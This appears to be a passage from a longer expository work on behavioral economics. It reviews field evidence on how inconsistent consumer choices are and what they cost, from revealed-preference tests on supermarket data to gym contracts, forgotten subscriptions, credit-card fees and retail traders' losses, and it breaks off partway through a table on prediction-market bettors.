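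Other evidence suggests that experience can help. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) found considerable evidence that markets make people more rational. For *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (2005), they ran a field experiment with more than 380 subjects aged 6 to 18. They provided the market experience themselves so that differences in rationality wouldn't simply reflect who had chosen to trade.

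In an experiment that Braga describes, Bohm asked people familiar with finance to choose between two delayed payments, 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen, and to price each. When the payments were hypothetical, at least 62% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. Among 32 finance students who bid real money, only 15% did, about the same as the 18% who reversed in the other direction. These students had not lost money to a money pump or practised in repeated auctions, so real stakes, perhaps combined with what they already knew, may have been enough to make reversals less common.

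But professional experience doesn't remove every mistake. Loomes and colleagues cite a 2002 study by List in which even professional sports-card dealers valued a set of goods less when it contained something extra, a violation of dominance known as "more is less". Haigh and List reported in 2005 that professional futures and options traders showed more myopic loss aversion than students. People with this bias invest less in a favourable gamble if they check its results often, because they then see more of the losses.

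## How inconsistent household choices are, and what that costs

Few people ever meet a trader running a money pump, but most leave long records of what they buy. Economists use these records to measure how inconsistent people's choices are, and they also check whether people who choose less consistently end up poorer.

### The generalized axiom

If a household buys one basket of food when another would have cost no more, economists say it has revealed a preference for the basket it bought. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles in these preferences. If a chain of revealed preferences runs from basket 1 to basket n, the household never buys basket n when basket 1 would have cost less. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they all fit one stable utility function in which more of any good is better.

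GARP is a weaker requirement than expected utility theory. It tests whether someone has a complete and transitive ranking that stays the same over time, but doesn't test independence or whether probabilities add up to 1.

A household can also pass the test because its budgets made failure impossible. If it could afford everything in March that it could afford in April, and more, no pair of purchases from those two months can violate GARP. So a household may pass only because its income changed much more than prices did.

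### The money pump index

A household either passes or fails GARP, so one with a single small slip fails just as a very inconsistent one does. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed measuring the size of a violation with a money pump index, the share of a consumer's spending that a trader could have extracted by exploiting inconsistent purchases.

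Suppose bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and a consumer buys four units of bread and two of cheese. The next week bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, and she buys two of bread and four of cheese. Each basket cost her 10 in the week she bought it, when the other would have cost 8. Using the scheme from the earlier shopping example, a trader would have gained 2 each week by selling her the basket she chose and buying the other. Over the two weeks the trader would have gained 4 of the 20 she spent, so the index is 20%.

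For a cycle of n purchases, where xₖ is the basket bought at prices pₖ and the basket after the last is the first again, the formula is:

index = Σₖ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σₖ pₖ·xₖ

The consumer in this example pays 20 whether or not there is a trader, because he charges the same prices as the shop. Her loss is the 4 she could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. Lanier and colleagues prove more generally that the most a trader could take without losing money in any round equals the least the consumer could have overspent, assuming the stable utility function that makes her look best. The money a trader could have taken therefore measures waste even when there is no trader. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of the market.

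Afriat's efficiency index, which is older, measures how far all budgets would have to shrink for the violations to disappear. In the bread and cheese example it is also 20%, but the two measures can differ widely. Suppose the other basket would have cost 9.90 in the first week and 6 in the second. The money pump index adds the gaps from both weeks and comes to 20.5%, but shrinking the budgets by 1% is enough to break the cycle.

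Echenique and colleagues average the index over all of a household's violations, so the average can rise even when the household becomes more consistent. Lanier and colleagues give an example with three purchases and four violations, worth 2, 2, 1 and 1 to a trader. A slight change to one purchase removes the two smaller violations, which raises the average from 1.5 to 2. The most a trader could take is 2 in both cases, because his best plan never used the smaller violations.

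### What supermarket records show

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly to reduce the effect of stockpiling. Of these households, 396 (80%) violated GARP at least once. Almost all of the violations appeared in comparisons of two periods, and checking cycles of three and four periods added only one household.

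The median index among households with violations was about 6%, but the index covers only the spending in the periods that make up a violation. The median household with violations had two inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. At the sample's average food spending of $213 a month, a trader could have taken about $50 from such a household over two years, or roughly 1% of what it spent on food.

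Even this may overstate how inconsistent the households were. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of purchases, mostly because they had coupons. A consistent shopper can look inconsistent if the recorded prices are wrong. Coupon discounts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit, and price errors of that size could explain every violation at the 5% significance level. The test rejects rationality too rarely by design, so Echenique and colleagues repeated it with smaller assumed errors. They had to cut the errors to a fifth of their original size before the test rejected rationality for even about 5% of the violations.

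They therefore couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were rational, but this is weak evidence that they were. The test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period. Some kinds of irrationality are also hard to detect in these data. When Echenique and colleagues simulated 494 households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four violated GARP, about a hundredth as many as among the real households. They argue that random choice is the wrong comparison because it can look very close to rational.

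In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) used two years of packaged food and drink purchases by 977 Denver-area households. They calculated the lowest cost of making each household's record consistent by deleting revealed preferences. In the bread and cheese example, deleting either preference costs 2 of the 20 spent, or 10%. The average for the Denver households was 0.16% of total spending, and the highest was 2.68%.

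But households choosing at random from the same budgets would have lost only 0.45% on average. The real households did better, though not by a wide margin. Their small losses therefore reflect the prices they faced as much as how carefully they chose.

Dean and Martin also combined the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one consumer. They had to delete preferences worth about 12% of spending, compared with about 8% for a pool of random households. A group of fairly consistent people with different tastes can therefore look like a very incoherent chooser. Yet households with more than one head were more consistent than those with only one, even though we might expect a couple's differing tastes to produce more violations.

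Tastes that change with the season could also produce violations. Echenique and colleagues looked for this in ice cream purchases and found no sign of it. Violations between summer and winter averaged 1.5% of spending, less than the 2.2% between winter and spring. Later evidence from China suggests that season does matter for some foods.

### Whether consistent shoppers are consistent elsewhere

If coherence were a general trait, people who shop consistently would also choose consistently between risky bets. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The data covered each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 consecutive months. In an experiment, the same people also made 22 choices, each time dividing 100 tokens between two accounts. The accounts had different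 exchange rates, and only one would pay out, with an even chance of it being either.

On average, the customers were about equally consistent in both settings. Removing all violations would have required shrinking budgets by 5.4% in the supermarket and 5.9% in the experiment. But a customer's score in one setting didn't predict her score in the other on any of the four measures Chen and colleagues used, which included the money pump index and Afriat's index.

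They also compared scores within each setting, using a second experiment with 302 other customers and further supermarket records. The table gives the rank correlations for Afriat's index.

| Choices compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Risky bets in the experiment and supermarket purchases | close to 0 |
| In the experiment: risky bets and sharing money with a stranger | 0.41 |
| In the experiment: risky bets and food | 0.31 |
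| In the experiment: sharing money and food | 0.25 |
| In the supermarket: different pairs of food categories | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| In the supermarket: different pairs of years | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Supermarket scores in one pair of years barely predict scores in another, so we shouldn't expect them to predict much else. This is partly because researchers have to reconstruct a shopper's budget from what she bought, and here they reduced all the meat she bought in a month to one quantity and one average price. Customers also had different tastes in spring than in autumn and winter, and they chose differently at mealtimes and when they bought discounted goods. A shopper with sensible reasons for each purchase could therefore violate GARP when economists combine her purchases into one record.

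Measurement probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about preferences, the correlations within the supermarket data rose substantially, but they still found no correlation between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in the experiment. This would make exploitation harder, because a seller who discovered that a customer chooses inconsistently between bets would learn almost nothing about how consistently she buys meat.

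Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills. They cite work by Stango and Zinman as part of the evidence that people's choice behaviours are related and reduce to a few common factors. *We Are All Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) sets out a taxonomy of consumer decision making and includes a measure of choice consistency developed for the Dutch study described next.

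### Consistency and wealth

The strongest evidence that inconsistent people end up poorer comes from a Dutch study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, working paper 2013, journal version 2014). In it, 1,182 adults each made 25 choices like those in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. On average, a person's budgets would have had to shrink by 12% to remove their violations of consistency. Younger people, men, and people with more income or education were more consistent.

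Choi and colleagues then compared these scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, those with a score one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%. For a household with the sample's median wealth of €93,000, 18% is about €17,000, far more than a trader could have taken from the American households' grocery shopping.

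Education explains little of the link between consistency and wealth. When Choi and colleagues stopped controlling for it, the estimated link grew by only about 7%. Cognitive ability is harder to rule out. Only 467 subjects had taken a test of it, which had three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Their scores were only weakly correlated with consistency, at 0.19. Each correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for the scores weakened the link somewhat. But Choi and colleagues had to give the remaining subjects the average score. A longer test taken by everyone might explain more of the link.

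Other studies are inconclusive. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who did better on a seven-question intelligence test made fewer dominated choices in the experiment, but their choices weren't significantly more consistent with GARP, either there or in the supermarket. Education didn't predict consistency in either setting. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, which suggests practice helps. Echenique and colleagues write that poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations, but only the income difference is statistically significant in their regressions.

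Choi and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that a general ability to make good decisions raises both consistency and wealth. This interpretation is harder to believe if people who choose consistently in an experiment don't also shop consistently. A narrower ability could still explain the result, since dividing points between two risky accounts is more like investing than like buying groceries. Managing more money might also make people more consistent, or some unmeasured trait might affect both consistency and wealth.

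If inconsistency reduces wealth, it may do so without anyone exploiting it. Choi and colleagues found that people with higher consistency scores kept less of their wealth in current and savings accounts and were more likely to own a home. Dutch tax law strongly favoured homes bought with a mortgage, so owning was often the better financial decision. A household that rented missed the tax advantage whether or not anyone profited from its inconsistency.

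GARP also misses some expensive mistakes. Someone who always puts every point in the first account satisfies it, because a utility function that counts only that account fits all her choices. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so her choice is dominated whenever the first account is the more expensive one. Choi and colleagues constructed a second score that also penalises such mistakes. By that measure, budgets would have had to shrink by 27% on average, instead of 12%. But the second score didn't help to predict wealth after they controlled for the ordinary one.

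### Evidence that incoherence is harmless

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016), a literature review by psychologists who doubt that coherence matters, found very little evidence that violating various rules of coherence leaves people worse off. Among 107 articles on money pumps and cyclic preferences, it found no case of anyone being exploited repeatedly through cyclic choices among three or more options. Among 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the rule they violate, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences then lost money, and all four are laboratory studies described in the previous section.

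In October 2011 Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers suggested ten studies. Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look, and the bets in that study were hypothetical.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't prove there are none. Most of the studies they found never tried to measure a cost, perhaps because researchers thought it was obvious, and researchers who looked for one and found nothing may not have published. Their survey also came before Choi and colleagues published the link between consistency and wealth. And because they used the names of coherence rules as search terms, they could easily have missed field studies of what firms earn from consumers' mistakes.

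The review counts more against the claim that real people get caught in money pumps. If this were common, at least one of so many researchers should have been able to name a case.

Arkes and colleagues also argue that some violations are sensible. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. His choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether a second apple is there, which violates a standard consistency rule. But he is being polite, and nobody could make money from him by adding and removing apples. His choices violate the rule only because the description of his options omits that taking the last apple is rude.

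There is equally little evidence that coherent beliefs help people. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied what academics, almost all of them economists, believed about a screening test for prostate cancer. As Arkes and colleagues describe the results, how closely a person's probabilities followed Bayes' rule was uncorrelated with how accurate those probabilities were. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg and colleagues found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. But the men's beliefs didn't explain whether they had taken the test, so inconsistent beliefs could have done little harm here.

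Arkes and colleagues know of only one experiment that looked for benefits of inconsistency. In 2011, Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems and measured in three ways whether their preferences stayed consistent over time. People who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than people who didn't, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

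Higher earnings don't prove that the inconsistent subjects did better by their own standards. Someone who always takes $100 today over $120 next month is consistent, but she earns less than someone who wavers between the two. If many of the consistent subjects were impatient, they may have earned less because they chose the earlier payments they preferred. Still, the result counts against the prediction that incoherent choosers end up with less money even if nobody tries to exploit them.

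## Field studies of firms that profit from consumer mistakes

Studies of household purchases measure inconsistency and then look for losses, whereas the studies in this section start from losses, usually in a company's own records, and try to identify the mistakes behind them. Of these mistakes, only dominated choices and reversed plans are incoherent in the strict sense, because a consumer with coherent preferences can still forecast wrongly or be inattentive.

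The table gives the likeliest mistake in five markets.

| Market | Likeliest mistake | Incoherent in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Gym memberships | Wrong forecast, often with a reversed plan | Partly |
| Forgotten subscriptions | Inattention | No |
| Credit-card late and over-limit fees | Inattention or wrong forecast | No |
| Mobile phone plans | Wrong forecast | No |
| Employers' health plans | Dominated choice | Yes, if the employee understood the plans |

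### Paying for a gym by the month

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years, using billing records and the cards that staff swiped at each visit. Members could pay by the month, with automatic renewal until they cancelled, or buy a whole year for the price of ten months. They could also buy a ten-visit pass, which cost $100 at the two larger clubs.

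Employers subsidised many of the memberships, so the main estimates cover 866 people who paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75 a month and came 4.4 times a month, or about $17 a visit. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Those who joined in the first six months of the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

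A monthly contract would have been a good choice for someone who went to the gym as often as people expect to. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 48 people at a California shopping mall, and the gym users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the following month. At that rate, the New England members would have paid about $8 a visit. They actually went only 4.2 times a month on average, according to the clubs' records. The survey was small and covered different people, but the gap is large enough to explain why so many members chose the wrong contract.

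One health insurer told its customers that they could either get 20% off a gym membership or pay $6 a visit. The 1,566 who took a monthly membership still paid an average of $10.31 a visit, so not knowing about the cheaper option doesn't explain why they overpaid.

Members were also slow to leave. Among those who had paid no joining fee, and so could rejoin cheaply, an average of 2.31 full months passed between the last visit and the end of the membership. They paid an average of $187 for those months, and one in five waited at least four months.

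Even a rational member might put off cancelling, because it takes a letter or a trip to the club and she may be less busy tomorrow. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long she would wait. Suppose that on one day in five she would pay $10 or less to avoid the trouble of cancelling, and that leaving saves her $2.33 a day. If she cancels on the first such day, she waits four days on average. She would hold out for an even easier day only if the expected wait cost her less than $10, which means it would be shorter than 4.3 days.

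A self-control problem makes a member wait longer to cancel, but only a little longer if she knows about it. In one simulation, a member would save $1 a day by cancelling, and she gives anything that happens later 70% of the weight she would give it today. If she foresees that she will feel the same tomorrow, she cancels within 15 days on average. If she expects to be more disciplined tomorrow, she waits more than 60 days, about as long as the real members did. Reversing a plan therefore costs her little money unless she fails to foresee the reversal.

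DellaVigna and Malmendier can't tell whether gym members misjudged their self-control or how efficiently they would get things done. If they misjudged their efficiency, they made a wrong forecast, but their preferences didn't reverse. DellaVigna and Malmendier also accept that pressure from sales staff could explain some of the findings. But members who paid more per visit tended to wait longer before cancelling, which suggests a common cause.

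### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens to subscriptions when a bank replaces a payment card. Subscribers usually have to enter the new card's details, so a subscription that would normally renew automatically lapses unless they act. Einav and colleagues used records from a large US card network to follow about 800,000 accounts with subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers.

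The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by 8 points a month around a card replacement. People soon bought as much petrol and as many groceries with the new card as with the old one, so they hadn't moved their spending to another card. In 2022, the Danish competition authority similarly found that subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel.

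Einav and colleagues estimated what this is worth to sellers by modelling a subscriber whose benefit from a service changes from month to month. When the benefit falls below the price, she cancels if she is attentive that month and otherwise pays again. The model fits the data best if subscribers are attentive in 18% of months on average, or about once every five or six months.

Subscribers' inattention raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87% compared with full attention, ranging from 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest effect, the average subscription lasts 14.2 months but would last only 3.9 if everyone paid attention. If that service cost $10 a month, the average subscriber would lose about $103.

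A second model assumes everyone pays attention but finds cancelling a nuisance. It fits the data about as well and implies an average revenue increase of 120%. But for three of the services, the nuisance would have to be at least three times as large as the net benefit a typical new subscriber gets from a month of service. Einav and colleagues find some of these estimates implausibly large and think inattention probably matters more, although they call their evidence circumstantial.

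About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study, so not everyone whose subscription lapsed wanted to leave. In *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on the research, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers. He calls this bad but says it is unclear how bad.

If sellers had to ask subscribers every six months whether they wanted to continue, the extra revenue would fall by 45% in the attention model and 48% in the other. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a less demanding "click-to-cancel" rule, though easier cancellation would do little for people who have forgotten they are paying. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect.

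### Who keeps the money from credit-card fees

Late fees and over-limit fees can catch cardholders who lose track of a due date or a balance, or who wrongly expect to avoid the charge. These fees resemble the additional price in the models of firms and naive consumers, where competition can return the money to consumers through a lower visible price. A law against the fees should therefore raise interest rates if card companies were using the fee revenue to lower them, and save cardholders money if the companies were keeping it.

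The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 made this testable because it covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which banks market and approve in much the same way. It stopped US banks from charging over-limit fees unless the cardholder had agreed to them in advance, and it restricted other fees. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared consumer and small-business cards using monthly records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks from 2008 to 2012. Fees on both kinds of card had followed parallel trends before the Act, so a later divergence was probably due to the law.

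The limits on fees reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of the average balance a year, or about $23 per account. Applied to all US credit-card debt, this comes to $11.9 billion a year. People with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account, and those with higher scores saved less than $8.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates or cut credit limits in response to the Act. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through higher interest charges, though they can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. Bank executives also expected to lose money. JPMorgan's chief executive said the Act would cost the bank up to $750 million a year in profits, and Bank of America put its own loss at $800 million. This is good evidence that banks had been keeping much of the fee revenue as profit, though the study covers only the two years after the Act.

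Some of the $11.9 billion came from people who made no mistake. Someone with an urgent bill may knowingly exceed her limit because she has no cheaper way to pay. But if all cardholders had fully considered the fees when choosing a card, banks could have replaced the fees with equally large interest charges without losing customers. Interest charges did not visibly increase, which suggests that many people had overlooked the fees.

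The Act also required monthly statements to show the payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of accounts paying at that rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest, about half a percent of what the fee limits saved. Heidhues and Kőszegi similarly note that many investors don't fully understand mutual fund fees, even though the law requires funds to disclose them.

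Competition may protect people better in other markets. Suppose a phone customer expects to use 400 minutes every month but alternates between 200 and 600. A plan with 400 included minutes looks ideal to her, but she pays for 200 extra minutes every second month. She is right about her average use but underestimates how much it varies. Grubb (2015), in *Behavioral Consumers in Industrial Organization*, calls this overprecision and describes it as a leading explanation for why people systematically choose the wrong calling plans.

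Grubb and Osborne fitted a model to customers' actual choices. They used it to predict that requiring companies to alert customers who passed their allowance would not have helped customers in 2002–2004, because companies would have changed their prices in response. A model's prediction is weaker evidence than the observed behaviour of banks after the CARD Act, but this one means the card results may not hold for every hidden charge.

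### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

An employee can lose money by choosing the wrong health plan even if she correctly predicts how much care she will need. Many US employers offer both a low-deductible and a high-deductible plan. The deductible is what she pays for care each year before the insurance contributes. Suppose the low-deductible plan can save her at most $1,000 on care but costs $1,500 more in premiums. If she chooses it, she loses at least $500, however healthy or ill she turns out to be.

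Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimate in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* that the high-deductible plan is financially better at roughly half of firms, across a wide range of medical needs. Choosing it would typically save an employee more than $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk.

A bad option harms only the people who choose it. Grubb cites work by Handel that documented employees choosing dominated health plans, and a study by Wilson and Waddams Price that found people making dominated choices between electricity suppliers. Some of these people may not have compared their options.

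An employee who cares too much about deductibles may choose the low-deductible plan even though it costs her more in total. Grubb argues that overweighting one part of a price can't explain dominated choices. That is true when an option is worse on every part, as with the more expensive of two identical tins of paint, but the low-deductible plan does have a better deductible.

### Whether firms design for the mistake

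Dominated health plans may exist without anyone designing them to exploit employees. People who expect large medical bills have more reason to choose the low-deductible plan. Their claims raise its average cost, and the employer passes the difference on to everyone in the plan through higher premiums. Liu and Sydnor present evidence that this process alone could produce dominated plans. The employer need not know that employees are choosing a dominated plan, or gain when they do.

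Gym contracts look more deliberate. In earlier work, DellaVigna and Malmendier derived the most profitable contract for customers who overestimate their self-control. It charges less for each visit than the visit costs to provide, because these customers will pay a high membership fee for cheap visits they won't make. It also renews automatically and takes some effort to cancel. Of the 97 Boston-area clubs they surveyed, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically and had no charge per visit.

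This agreement between theory and practice doesn't prove intent. Grubb notes that loss-averse people may also want flat fees, and a club might offer them for that reason alone. The benefit to customers is less obvious when a seller makes cancelling difficult, as Fraccaroli, Mahoney and Thabet found many newspapers doing in 2024.

Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest a more general test. Rational customers would assume a hidden charge is high, so a firm would gain nothing by hiding it. If a firm clearly prefers to hide a charge, it probably has naive customers.

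Automatic renewal lets a firm profit most from its least attentive customers without knowing who they are. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of subscribers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that can indicate low financial sophistication. These subscribers were less attentive, and the ratio of sellers' actual revenue to their revenue under full attention was on average 75% higher for this group.

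The savings from the CARD Act are also weak evidence of targeting. Borrowers with low credit scores saved the most because they had been paying the most in fees, but they may have paid those fees because they were short of money. Neither study shows banks or subscription services making worse offers to people they had identified as naive.

### Customers who protect themselves

Some customers foresee their mistakes. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain ran a field experiment with a European newspaper where some subscriptions renewed automatically and others ended unless the reader renewed. As Einav and colleagues report, fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic, so some of those who declined must have expected to forget or put off cancelling. A seller that relies on inertia loses these customers at the start. The 87% increase in revenue doesn't include this loss, because it counts only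 people who had already subscribed.

People who know they tend to pay hidden fees may also choose a different kind of seller. Grubb describes a model by Bubb and Kaufman in which such people use credit unions, which are non-profit and so have less reason to charge hidden fees. Banks keep the customers who avoid the fees and those who wrongly expect to avoid them. In this model, a customer who knows she is careless with her balance can protect herself without becoming more careful.

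Other firms sell protection. Several companies now find and cancel unwanted subscriptions for their customers, and they charge for this by subscription.

Careful shoppers can protect careless ones, depending on the mistake. If some people fail to find the lowest price, those who search force sellers to keep prices down for everyone. With hidden fees, careless shoppers may instead subsidise careful ones. Some mistakes change what people buy but not what they pay. Grubb cites a study which found that sunny weather influenced purchases of convertibles but not their market prices.

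The type of contract protected gym members from overpaying more than experience did. Members who started on a monthly contract and were still enrolled after 18 months paid $20.59 a visit over the next six months, more than when they joined. Members who started on an annual contract also overpaid at first, at about $15 a visit. But their contracts ended automatically, and many who rarely came did not renew. The 35 members whom the study could follow into a second year paid about $11 a visit. Over their whole membership, people who started on an annual contract lost nothing on average.

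Monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after the first year. Their losses were too small to drive most of them out of the market.

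## Investors and bettors who keep losing

Gym members and forgetful subscribers usually lose a few hundred dollars. People who trade shares and options or place bets can lose much more, and their markets are the kind that the selection theorems describe. If competition drives out people who make mistakes, it should drive them out of these markets first.

### What individual traders lose

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household earned 16.4% a year on its shares and turned over 75% of its portfolio annually. The households that traded most earned 11.4%, while the market returned 17.9%.

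At those rates, even the most active households nearly doubled their money in six years. But the selection theorems are about relative wealth. If these households had added no money, their wealth relative to that of someone who held the whole market would have halved about every 12 years. The average household's relative wealth would have halved about every 54 years.

Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, studied every investor's trades in Taiwan from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individuals' return as a group by 3.8 percentage points a year. Their losses, including commissions and taxes, were equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product, or about $32 billion according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from trading, and nearly half of those profits went to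 foreign institutions.

Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, do even worse. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti studied people who began day trading Brazilian equity futures between 2013 and 2015 (*Day trading for a living?*). Of the 19,646 who started (LeCompte, *Day Trading a Bust?*), 1,551 lasted 300 sessions (BloombergQuint, *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would’ve Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*), so about 92% had stopped by then. Of those who persisted, 97% lost money and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller.

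The most successful trader made an average of $310 a day, but his daily results had a standard deviation of $2,560. With results that variable, chance could easily move a 300-day average by $150 in either direction, so even the best of 1,551 traders may just have been lucky. Chague and colleagues found no evidence that day traders learned from experience.

The largest of these records comes from India. In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, Patankar and Rath (2026) analysed futures and options trading for the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individual traders lost money after costs. Counting winners, traders lost an average of ₹117,000 each and ₹917 billion in total. These figures cover the clients of 15 brokers, about 90% of individual traders.

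Patankar and Rath also calculated gains and losses before costs for everyone in the market. Individuals lost about ₹720 billion. Firms trading with their own money gained ₹440 billion, foreign investors gained ₹140 billion, and companies, mutual funds and partnerships together gained the remaining ₹140 billion. Ten firms earned about three quarters of the ₹440 billion. Almost all the profits of trading firms and foreign investors went to those that had used an algorithm for at least one trade.

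### Fees, overtrading and wrong beliefs

Trading costs account for most of the losses in Barber and Odean's data, but not in India. Business Today's *₹91,685 cr lost* reports that individuals there paid about ₹248 billion in transaction costs. That is 27% of their net loss, and the rest went to other traders.

Frequent traders of futures and options in India lose more in total because they trade so much more. Mint's *Retail F&O losses ease, but frequent traders continue to bear the brunt* reports that people who traded on more than 100 days lost an average of ₹276,000, compared with ₹22,000 for other traders. The frequent traders accounted for 94% of turnover and 87% of losses, so they lost less than half as much per rupee traded as the others did.

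Many traders probably overestimate how well they can forecast. Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain both the high level of trading and the poor results. An overconfident trader may still be coherent. If he believes a share will rise by 5%, it makes sense for him to pay 2% in costs to buy it.

Indian traders' preference for buying options may also reflect wrong beliefs about the odds. An option gives its buyer the right to trade at a fixed price until a certain date, and it expires worthless if the market doesn't move far enough in the right direction. About 97% of the traders mainly buy options, and ETV Bharat's *Nearly 9 In 10 Individual Derivatives Traders Lost Money In FY26* (2026) reports that buyers did substantially worse than sellers. But some buyers may know the odds and enjoy a long shot, which violates no axiom.

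Incoherence itself is much harder to find in these records. In Taiwan, virtually all of individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price that someone else is already offering. Suppose the lowest price any seller will accept for a share is 101 and the highest any buyer will pay is 99. Someone who buys and then sells with aggressive orders loses 2, even though the market hasn't moved. If he does this repeatedly for no reason, he is in effect money-pumping himself.

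But the trader may have read some news, needed cash or enjoyed trading. None of the four studies compares people's trades with their stated probabilities or plans, so none can distinguish a trader who sensibly changed his mind from one whose preferences form a cycle. These losses are good evidence about whether markets eliminate people who trade badly, but poor evidence about what incoherence costs.

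### Why losing traders don't run out

Many losing traders leave. Patankar and Rath report that about 4.6 million of the 10.6 million Indians who traded in the year to March 2025 didn't trade the next year. But 2.1 million new traders arrived, and the total fell only to about 8.75 million. These numbers imply that about 650,000 earlier traders came back after sitting out the year to March 2025.

This was the first fall in ten years, and it followed new rules that restricted weekly contracts and raised the minimum contract size. If people kept leaving and joining at these rates, the number of individual traders would settle at about 6.3 million rather than fall to zero. At that level, the 43% who leave each year would be replaced by the 2.7 million who join or return.

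Traders who stay don't seem to improve. SEBI found that about 90% of those who kept trading after two consecutive years of losses lost money again the following year. That is close to the 87.7% loss rate for all traders, so two losing years are weak evidence that a trader is worse than the others.

Traders who keep losing can continue because they earn wages. Prokerala's *88.5 pc of traders under 30 lost money in F&O trading* (2026) reports that 73% of traders earned less than ₹500,000 a year and that this group bore 53% of the losses. That implies an average loss of roughly ₹85,000, or at least 17% of their income, although SEBI had income data for only about half of the traders. Patankar and Rath found that 35% of those who had traded in the previous two years held no shares or equity funds, so many can't have been living off a portfolio.

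Suppose a trader pays ₹10,000 of his wages into his account every month and then loses a fifth of the balance. The balance before each loss climbs towards ₹50,000, where the monthly loss equals his deposit. He then loses ₹120,000 a year, about the Indian average, for as long as he has a job.

The selection theorems rule this out by assumption. In the rain market described earlier, traders can bet only what their previous bets have left them. More general versions let traders earn income, but they assume a complete market, in which people can sell all their future wages today. A trader with wrong beliefs would gradually sell his future wages to better forecasters until he had almost nothing left to consume. In reality nobody will buy decades of a person's future wages, so each payday gives a losing trader new money to bet.

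The theorems also apply to a fixed group of traders over an unlimited period, with no newcomers. In India, almost a quarter of the individuals who traded in the year to March 2026 were new. Even if the market eventually drove out every current losing trader, newcomers could replace them, leaving just as many losing traders in ten years.

### Casual bettors and professionals

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, like the rain tickets in the earlier examples. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that trading on the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, totaled nearly $24 billion in April 2026.

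*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups Kalshi election bettors by number of trades. It calculates returns as profits after fees divided by the amount of money traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
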